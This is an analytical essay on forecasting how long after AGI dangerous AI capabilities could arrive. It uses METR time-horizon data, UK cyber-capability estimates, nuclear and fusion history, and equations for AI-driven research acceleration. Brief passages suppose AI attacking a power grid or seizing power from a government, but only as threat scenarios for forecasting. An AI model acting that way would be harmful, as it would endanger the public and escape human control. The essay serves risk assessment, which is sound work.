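Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects language models as the starting point, and he left Meta to found a company that is pursuing a different approach. In September 2026 he was still calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate because a language model produces its answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a 1 per cent chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 100 pieces stays on course with probability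 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and one of 1,000 pieces almost never does.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model can't notice and repair its mistakes, and current systems often can. Astra's cybersecurity results would be hard to explain if every early error led to failure. More broadly, according to a reply in Astral Codex Ten's question session with the AI Futures Project, models trained to reason have repeatedly undermined the idea that language models have fixed limits. LeCun also argues that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves from something richer than text. The 2026 results in coding and mathematics do little to counter that argument. Hassabis, who disagrees with LeCun about language models, said in January that robotics was still far behind human physical skill.

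All of these people have a financial stake in the answer. Altman sells the models that he says are nearly enough, while Sutskever and LeCun raise money for alternatives. That is a reason to look at their arguments rather than count how many of them hold each view.

### Whether the danger needs the missing idea

Nearly all of these statements are timelines for AGI, so they give little evidence about the interval after it. Heath reported for The Verge that Altman, speaking at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, guessed that AGI would arrive sooner and matter less than most people thought, and that "a long continuation" would lead from there to superintelligence. Even if he is right that building AGI is an engineering problem, the steps after it could still pose a scientific one.

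*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Only new paradigms require, by definition, an idea that no one has had yet. If any one of the four would be enough, the time to superintelligence depends on the fastest route. A forecaster who thinks scaling will fall short therefore still has to rule out coordination and self-improvement before expecting a long wait.

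Some dangers may not need AGI as Hassabis defines it. He would not call a system AGI until it could do what Einstein did with general relativity, and *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for this. An AI doesn't need to discover new physics to attack a power grid. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity while Hassabis was still listing continual learning among the unsolved problems. Seizing power from a government, however, might require months of campaigning against people who keep changing their defences, and a system that can't learn from experience could do badly at that. A forecaster should therefore sort the remaining steps into engineering and science separately for each danger, because the same missing idea may be essential to one and irrelevant to another.

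### The atomic bomb

The history of the atomic bomb shows how a step can move from science to engineering while people are forecasting it. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing neutrons that split more atoms. He did not know which element would sustain this reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence for such an element in Berlin in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

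| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1939 | Enrico Fermi gives a chain reaction about a 10 per cent chance, as Szilard later recalled | Fermi's team achieved one on 2 December 1942 |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard helped to write, calls a bomb conceivable and gives no date | The first test came six years later |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee expects material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | About a year and a half too early |
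| November 1941 | A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences expects bombs in three or four years | The first bombs were ready in under four years |
| December 1942 | The project's leaders see a good chance of a bomb in the first half of 1945 | The first test was on 16 July 1945 |
| December 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expects the first uranium bomb around 1 August 1945 | The United States dropped it on 6 August |

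The forecasts became much better as the unknowns disappeared. If Anyone Builds It points out that Szilard could not have added to the 1939 letter that the first weapon would be ready in six years, although he understood the possibility as well as anyone. In a March 1940 memorandum, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the bomb look much more practical by calculating that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough. The true amount was many times greater, but the calculation still identified a task people could start on, separating the isotope.

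The chain reaction of December 1942 removed another major doubt, and the test followed two years and seven months later. Money helped keep the project on schedule. The Americans spent about two billion dollars and, since they did not know which way of making bomb material would work, pursued several at once.

Even at that stage, new scientific problems could arise. In 1944 researchers at Los Alamos found that plutonium from the project's reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simple gun design, which fires one piece of material into another. They needed implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. In a December 1944 memorandum, Groves could predict almost to the week when the uranium bomb would be ready, but he reported that unsolved scientific difficulties had ended hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring. The team solved them in time to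 test an implosion device in July 1945, before the uranium bomb was used.

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would follow were much worse. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, thought in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought it might take as long as twenty. In October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible, and it repeated those dates in July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

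For Soviet scientists, building an atomic bomb was mostly engineering, since Hiroshima had shown that it was possible and spies had supplied details of the plutonium design. The Americans knew that the method worked, but their forecast of the first Soviet bomb was still almost four years too late because they underestimated how much uranium ore the Soviet Union could obtain and how much espionage had helped. Similarly, someone outside a secretive AI company may judge correctly that the remaining steps are engineering but not know how much computing power the company has or how many of those steps it has completed.

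### Controlled fusion

Controlled fusion is the obvious opposite case. Physicists in Cambridge fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in 1934, and the United States set off a full-scale fusion explosion in November 1952. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. The physics of the reaction was well established. In Britain, John Lawson had worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must be confined, for a reactor to produce more energy than it consumed.

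Nobody knew how to meet those conditions. At the temperatures required, the fuel becomes a plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasmas of the 1950s twisted out of their magnetic containers in ways theory had not predicted. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, announced that he was 90 per cent certain a machine called ZETA had produced fusion by heating its fuel. The scientists withdrew the claim within months. The 1955 forecasters knew that the reaction worked and what conditions it required, and could easily have mistaken this for knowing how to create those conditions.

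The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. Its plan was to produce, by the end of September 2012, more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. It succeeded on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Seventy years after Bhabha's forecast, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to the public.

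Some fusion researchers would object that the delay was mostly due to a lack of money. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with several levels of funding. The plan projected a demonstration power plant in about 1990 at the highest level and never at the lowest, and Congress then provided even less than the lowest. So fusion may partly be an engineering problem that governments didn't fund adequately, though we can't know whether more money would have been enough.

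These two histories are weak evidence about AI. People remember them because one went unusually fast and the other unusually slowly, so they are not a fair sample of technologies. Even if they were, someone who started with no view about how often such projects go quickly could conclude only, with 90 per cent confidence, that the true frequency is between about 14 and 86 per cent. The histories are more useful as a warning that a reaction that works in a bomb or a laboratory isn't necessarily a prototype of the machine people want to build.

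### Putting the judgement into numbers

Most forecasters will be unsure whether the steps after the milestone are engineering or science. They can put a probability on each and calculate the resulting interval. The inputs below are illustrative.

- If the steps are engineering, the interval is equally likely to be any length between one and three years. The average is two.
- If the steps are science, people first wait for the missing idea, with the same chance of finding it in every month and an average wait of ten years. They then need two years to build the system. The average is twelve.

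A wait with a constant chance of ending is called exponential. It is a reasonable model of a search in which nobody can tell how close they are.

With *p* as the probability of engineering, the mean interval is:

mean = 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*)

If the probability of engineering is 60 per cent, the mean time is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6 years. The median is much shorter, at 2.6 years, when 48 per cent of all futures have reached the catastrophic capability through engineering and about 2 per cent through science. By the 90th percentile, all the engineering futures have reached it, so the last 10 per cent must come from the 40 per cent that are science. A quarter of the science futures therefore remain, which happens after 2 + 10 × ln 4 years, or about 16.

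| Probability of engineering | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| 60% | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 6 years | 16 years |
| 40% | 1.5 years | 3.8 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 20% | 2.0 years | 6.7 years | 10 years | 23 years |

At 60 per cent, the mean is more than twice the median because a few very long waits raise it. Only 18 per cent of futures last more than ten years, but those last twenty on average, so they contribute 3.6 of the 6 years in the mean. If the average wait for the idea were twenty years instead of ten, the mean would rise from 6 to 10 years, while the median would move by about two weeks. Two people could therefore agree on the median but report very different means because they disagree about the long waits, for which there is the least evidence.

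For safety planning, the 10th percentile may matter more than either. It moves by only about two months when the probability that the remaining steps are engineering falls from 60 to 40 per cent. In both cases, a government that wants a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time has to prepare for an interval of well under two years, so it doesn't need to decide first whether Altman or Sutskever is right.

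The expected wait can also grow if nothing happens. Someone who begins at 60 per cent expects to wait six years. If three years pass without the danger appearing, the engineering possibilities have been ruled out and only the search for an idea remains, so the expected further wait rises to ten years. Real evidence would be less clear-cut, since an engineering project can overrun, but a few uneventful years should still make the forecaster more doubtful that the method was known.

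The calculation allows no interval shorter than a year, so it leaves out the possibility that the danger arrives with the milestone or before it. A forecaster who thinks this is likely would need to add a third branch with an interval of zero.

### When AI does the research

The strongest objection to the science branch is that AI would be doing the science. The branch's ten-year wait may be a fair guess for human researchers, but if the interval starts when AI fully automates AI research, there would already be a huge new supply of researchers. A company could run many thousands of copies of the AI day and night, and add more by buying more chips. It could then get the missing ideas by adding computing power, so the science branch would begin to look like engineering.

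Sutskever's own account of the history partly supports this objection. He said that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the current era of AI in 2012, took two graphics chips to build. He also said that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. If major ideas can be tested with so few chips and the field has, as he put it, more companies than ideas, a large population of AI researchers might find the next one quickly.

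Patel replied that people came to trust the transformer only as they tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how a company with fifty ideas would know which was the next transformer. Suppose that a convincing test takes three months and uses all the company's chips. Testing all fifty ideas would take twelve and a half years, and AI researchers who produced another five hundred ideas overnight would not shorten that. Researchers with good enough judgement to pick the best five could finish in fifteen months, but it is not clear that running more copies of the same model improves its judgement.

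Hassabis made a similar point about judgement in February 2026. According to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he thought finding the right question or hypothesis was much harder than solving a conjecture. The most striking AI results in mathematics have come from solving conjectures. A correct proof is easy to reward in training because a computer can check it, whereas no computer can immediately check whether a research question was worth asking.

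Physical experiments are even harder to speed up. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that chipmaking depends on thousands of settings that engineers learn by trial and error, so greater intelligence would still need time and experiments. But the commenter also argued that a thousand minds as good as the mathematician John von Neumann's, directing robots around the clock, could get far more from each trial. These delays may not matter much if the missing idea concerns software, but they would matter more if the danger depends on new hardware or laboratory biology.

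The two-branch calculation can show how much the forecast depends on whether AI speeds up the whole search for the missing idea. This example keeps the probability of engineering at 60 per cent and assumes that AI researchers search five times as fast as people. If the whole search speeds up, the average wait for the idea falls from 10 years to 2, the mean interval from 6 years to 2.8, and the 90th percentile from 16 years to about 5. If half of the 10 years consists of experiments that can't go any faster, the average wait falls only to 6 years, the mean interval to 4.4, and the 90th percentile to about 10. The median stays close to two and a half years in both cases.

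## Extrapolating measured AI progress

If the remaining steps look like engineering, a forecaster can measure how fast AI has been improving and work out when it would become dangerous at the same pace. This requires a measure of ability, the present level on that measure, the time it takes to double, and the level at which AI would be dangerous. The calculation is then:

time to danger = log₂(danger level ÷ present level) × doubling time

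The logarithm is the number of doublings. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so an ability that doubles every six months would grow eightfold in a year and a half.

Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026. If AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work for one person, the horizon would have to double about seven times from 16 hours. That would take about 20 months if it doubles every 89 days, 28 months if it doubles every four months, and 49 months if it doubles every seven.

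The 2,000-hour danger threshold is an assumption, since nobody has shown that an AI able to do a year of software work could cause a catastrophe, or that one limited to a month of work could not. The table gives the number of months needed to get from 16 hours to each of three possible thresholds.

| Danger level | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
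| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 30 | 41 | 72 |

Raising the danger level tenfold always adds 3.3 doublings, which take about ten months at the fastest of these rates and 23 months at the slowest. A forecaster who is very unsure of the danger level can therefore still get a usable range if the doubling time is right.

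The formula gives the time from today, so to get the time from the milestone, the forecaster replaces the present level with the level at the milestone. If AI becomes an automated coder when its horizon reaches a month of work, and becomes dangerous at a year, the ratio is 12. That is 3.6 doublings, or about 10, 14 or 25 months at the three rates. An error in measuring today's models doesn't affect this interval. But the estimate assumes that the doubling time stays the same after the milestone, when AI would be doing much of the research, and nobody has measurements from that period.

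### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering. The blog emptysqua.re explains the scoring in a review of the original study. People failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or hadn't finished after eight hours. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

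The AI attempts the same tasks with no time limit. No single test could cover both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set of 66 small steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and another of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

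For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the AI's 50 per cent time horizon, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the AI's chance of success is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that METR's 80 per cent horizon comes from the same curve, so METR can publish both figures from one set of results.

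A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI may finish them in a few minutes. The AI can't necessarily do half of everything people do in two working days, because METR's tasks are only a small selection of human work.

### Choosing a doubling time

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised the test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later measurements by METR and other groups gave a doubling time of about four months.

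Estimating a trend over a long period includes more models, so one unusual result affects the estimate less, but it also averages over years when developers trained AI differently. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, put recent growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024, and attributed much of the change to reinforcement learning. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning while that share is small, by moving chips from other work, but after the share becomes large, that computing power can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply.

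By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gave new METR results for public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, and going from 40 hours to 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

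A combined trend can also speed up when none of its parts do. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. A chart of the best AI at each date can bend upwards in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead. Plotting each company separately shows whether this has happened.

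### The UK's cybersecurity series

The UK's AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, which are closer to a recognised danger than most software work. It first estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, new models had also exceeded this faster trend.

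Seven doublings take 56 months at the institute's first rate and 33 at its second, so the revision alone would shorten a forecast by almost two years. Both changes were in the same direction, as we should expect if growth is speeding up and each estimate includes data from a slower past. But a few unusually strong models could produce the same pattern, so forecasters can't safely assume that the next revision will also shorten the doubling time. A sensible precaution is to calculate the forecast with both the long-run doubling time and a recent one, and publish both results.

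### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public models can be months behind the ones that a company uses internally, so Anthropic let METR measure progress that outsiders can't normally see. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and Anthropic denied a small number of their data requests (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

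METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

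The confidence interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The lower figure matters for forecasting AI as a whole, because Anthropic's own index would have risen faster than the frontier if the company started behind and caught up. Infobae reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

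The next table shows how much this range matters. It uses four months as the earlier doubling time, assumes that horizon growth speeds up by the same factor as index growth, and again covers growth from 16 hours to 2,000.

| Growth compared with the earlier rate | Doubling time | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3.6 months | 25 months |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 20 months |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 months | 15 months |
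| 2.9 times | 1.4 months | 10 months |

A forecaster should not make this adjustment to a doubling time estimated from the newest models, because those models may already reflect the faster pace, and the forecaster would then count it twice.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought none of them could explain why it had lasted. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be partly right,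 since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing its training compute any faster.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide progress. If AI made half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half was spent waiting for experiments that took as long as before, the whole project would be only 1.8 times as fast. METR had also criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little information about the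 overall risk.

AI was helping mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. This gives some support for extending the trend by about a year, but most of the waits in these tables are longer than that.

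According to Mother Jones, OpenAI published research in November that used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Yet some of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. Anthropic's larger increase may reflect a better way of using AI in research, or the company may have been catching up. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

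### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. The redactions cover most of the key evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate. METR kept the right to say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. Its conclusions did depend on the redacted material, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

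Sam McCandlish worried about giving competitors a roadmap, partly because faster rivals would increase the risks that concerned METR. He also called the details commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Critics with differing views of the risk all wanted more evidence. Naam said it was irresponsible to hide the best evidence if a company expects AI to double its pace of progress, and he cited OpenAI's more detailed publications as an example to follow. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion, quoted by Mother Jones, wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who finds the risk far more pressing, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but wanted fewer redactions and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

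Some critics also question how independent METR can be when it relies on a company's cooperation for access. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR now requires anyone in this position to withdraw. METR has also criticized Anthropic's August risk report, saying after reading the public and private versions that the public one understated the acceleration.

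McCandlish's argument is convincing for technical methods that a competitor could copy. It is a weaker reason to avoid outside review, because a second group could read the full report in confidence without revealing those methods to competitors. Until that happens, the 80 per cent figure is an expert opinion from people who saw the data, and a forecaster should give it a wider range than a result anyone can reproduce.

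### What the time horizon leaves out

A test can measure an AI's limit only if it includes tasks that the AI usually fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems. The model's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that his team was serious in calling the measurement "extremely noisy". If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in 35 months starting from the bottom of that interval, or in 20 months starting from the top.

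METR's November update added much longer tasks so that it can test stronger models, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the task lengths as estimates of how long people would need. Paying enough experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive, and errors in these estimates would shift the whole upper end of the scale.

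A 50 per cent success rate is also far from reliable. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. If its 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours, then *β* is 1 and the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 16 ÷ (16 + *t*). The AI would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. A company that needs 80 per cent reliability on year-long projects would wait for nine doublings instead of seven, which adds eight months at a doubling time of four months.

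An attacker who can try many times may need much less than 50 per cent reliability. The same curve gives Mythos Preview a 0.8 per cent chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, so a hundred independent attempts would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one success. This calculation is far too simple, because METR never tested tasks of that length and an AI that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Still, a danger that allows many attempts could arrive before the 50 per cent horizon reaches the full length of the task.

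Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, drawing partly on METR's own account, notes that a computer can score the answers automatically, the AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely tight, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. He concludes that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or become dangerous. That goes too far, since hacking into computers is dangerous, a machine can check whether it succeeded, and AI got much better at it over the same period. But his criticism is a good reason not to treat a 2,000-hour horizon as the ability to do any job that takes a year.

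Some of METR's November tests required judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such judgement is harder to train than coding or mathematics because a computer can't check it immediately. If AI research depends heavily on judgement, the time horizon could reach 2,000 hours before AI can do the research alone.

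METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made 82 improvements, which cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person about 16 hours and cost about $2,500.

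METR tested six AI models, each of which could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. These are modest results on a real research problem, but the models were older than GPT-6 Astra and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The measure is too new to give a reliable doubling time, but it would be a useful check on the time horizon if METR repeated it with each new generation of models.

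### Naam's evidence from real work

Naam's November 2026 case against the trend uses records of AI at work inside OpenAI and Google. In September, OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates from January to July on research tasks of different lengths. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. In November, OpenAI extended its series with more detail and a revised method.

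From these records, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. METR-style horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. He says the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

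METR had expected part of this gap. Its task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and someone who already knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and notes that the AI 2027 team had also warned that benchmark times and real times could differ widely. Even after allowing for a full factor of ten, the AI's horizon on real work is three or four times shorter than the estimates suggest.

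If the 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-research horizons stays constant, it only delays the danger by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. At the same pace, going from a 16-minute horizon to 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings, or more than four years. The danger threshold must be measured on the same tasks as the horizon, though. A 2,000-hour threshold chosen for METR's tasks can't be reused for OpenAI's, because an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon on the benchmark might manage only about 60 hours of real research.

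Naam's claim about growth is more damaging to the forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied. If he is right, the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is widening and the benchmark's doubling time is too short for real research, so adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecasts.

However, that comparison covers only four months, and METR's trend implies little more than one doubling in that time. Employees also choose which tasks to give the AI. As models improve, employees may hand over harder tasks that would take a person the same amount of time, so the success rate on tasks of that length could stay flat while the AI gets better. A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but is less like real work. OpenAI could get both advantages by saving a sample of real tasks and giving the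 same sample to every new model.

Naam's figures are probably the better guide to how soon AI could run a research programme alone, since they come from research work itself. They are a poorer guide to dangers that depend on a narrower skill. For example, in the autumn when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its researchers could rely on AI for only about 16 minutes of work at a time.

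## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Once AI takes over AI research, the pace of progress, which extrapolation treats as fixed, will depend on the AI itself. Progress could accelerate until years' worth happens in months, or slow down because the remaining improvements are too hard to find. Forecasters build mathematical models to estimate which is more likely and how quickly it would happen.

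### The loop

Suppose a company's AI becomes able to do all of the company's AI research. The loop then has four steps:

1. The company runs many copies of the AI on its chips.
2. The copies look for better software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into capable AI.
3. Better software lets the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones.
4. The stronger workforce goes back to step 2.

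Better chips would help too, but they take years to design, manufacture and install, whereas a company can use a new algorithm almost at once. Many models therefore hold the number of chips fixed. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that comes from software alone.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers with the first expert-level AI. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, in a day, and an AI produces about half a million tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

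A large workforce doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a year and leaves the company with twice as many AI researchers. The second doubling then takes nine months if it needs 1.5 times as much research as the first, but 18 months if it needs three times as much.

### The equation

Most of the models use an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress in general:

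dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is software quality, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality divides its growth rate by 2^β.

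After full automation, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives the growth rate of software quality, *g*:

g = (1/A) dA/dt = C A^ε, where ε = λ − β

*C* is another constant. As software gets better, its progress speeds up if ε is positive and slows if ε is negative. Writers more often report the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0. The ratio shows whether progress accelerates, but working out how quickly requires ε.

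Because *A* grows at the rate *g*, and *g* is proportional to A^ε, *g* itself grows at the rate εg. This means that 1/*g* falls steadily from its starting value, 1/*g*₀:

1/g = 1/g₀ − εt

The pace is ten times its starting value when 1/*g* has fallen to a tenth of 1/*g*₀, so:

time to a tenfold faster pace = 0.9 ÷ (ε g₀)

Suppose that software efficiency is tripling every year when the loop begins. Then *g*₀ is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

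| ε | Pace after one year | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times the starting pace | 1.6 years |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 4.1 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | Never |
| −0.2 | 0.8 times | Never |

The starting pace matters as much as ε. Handing research to millions of AI workers might speed it up immediately, before the feedback loop completes its first cycle. If progress became five times as fast on the first day, a further tenfold increase at ε = 0.5 would take four months instead of 1.6 years.

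### The model's infinity

When ε is positive, 1/*g* reaches zero after 1/(ε g₀) years, which is 1.8 years for ε = 0.5 and 4.6 years for ε = 0.2. Software in the model then becomes infinitely good, which is impossible because chips run at a limited speed and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares this to infinities in physics, which show that a model has stopped describing the system and that something it leaves out must take over earlier. The model can still describe the years before that well, just as exponential growth describes the start of many processes that later level off.

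Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, in which *A* eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at all times. Someone can therefore reject the claim that growth reaches infinity and still expect very fast progress.

Ord argues that most models neglect the generation time, which is how long an AI takes to produce its successor. If every generation takes at least a month, at most 24 fit into two years, and 24 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. He expects a period of accelerating progress to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

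### How quickly ideas get harder to find

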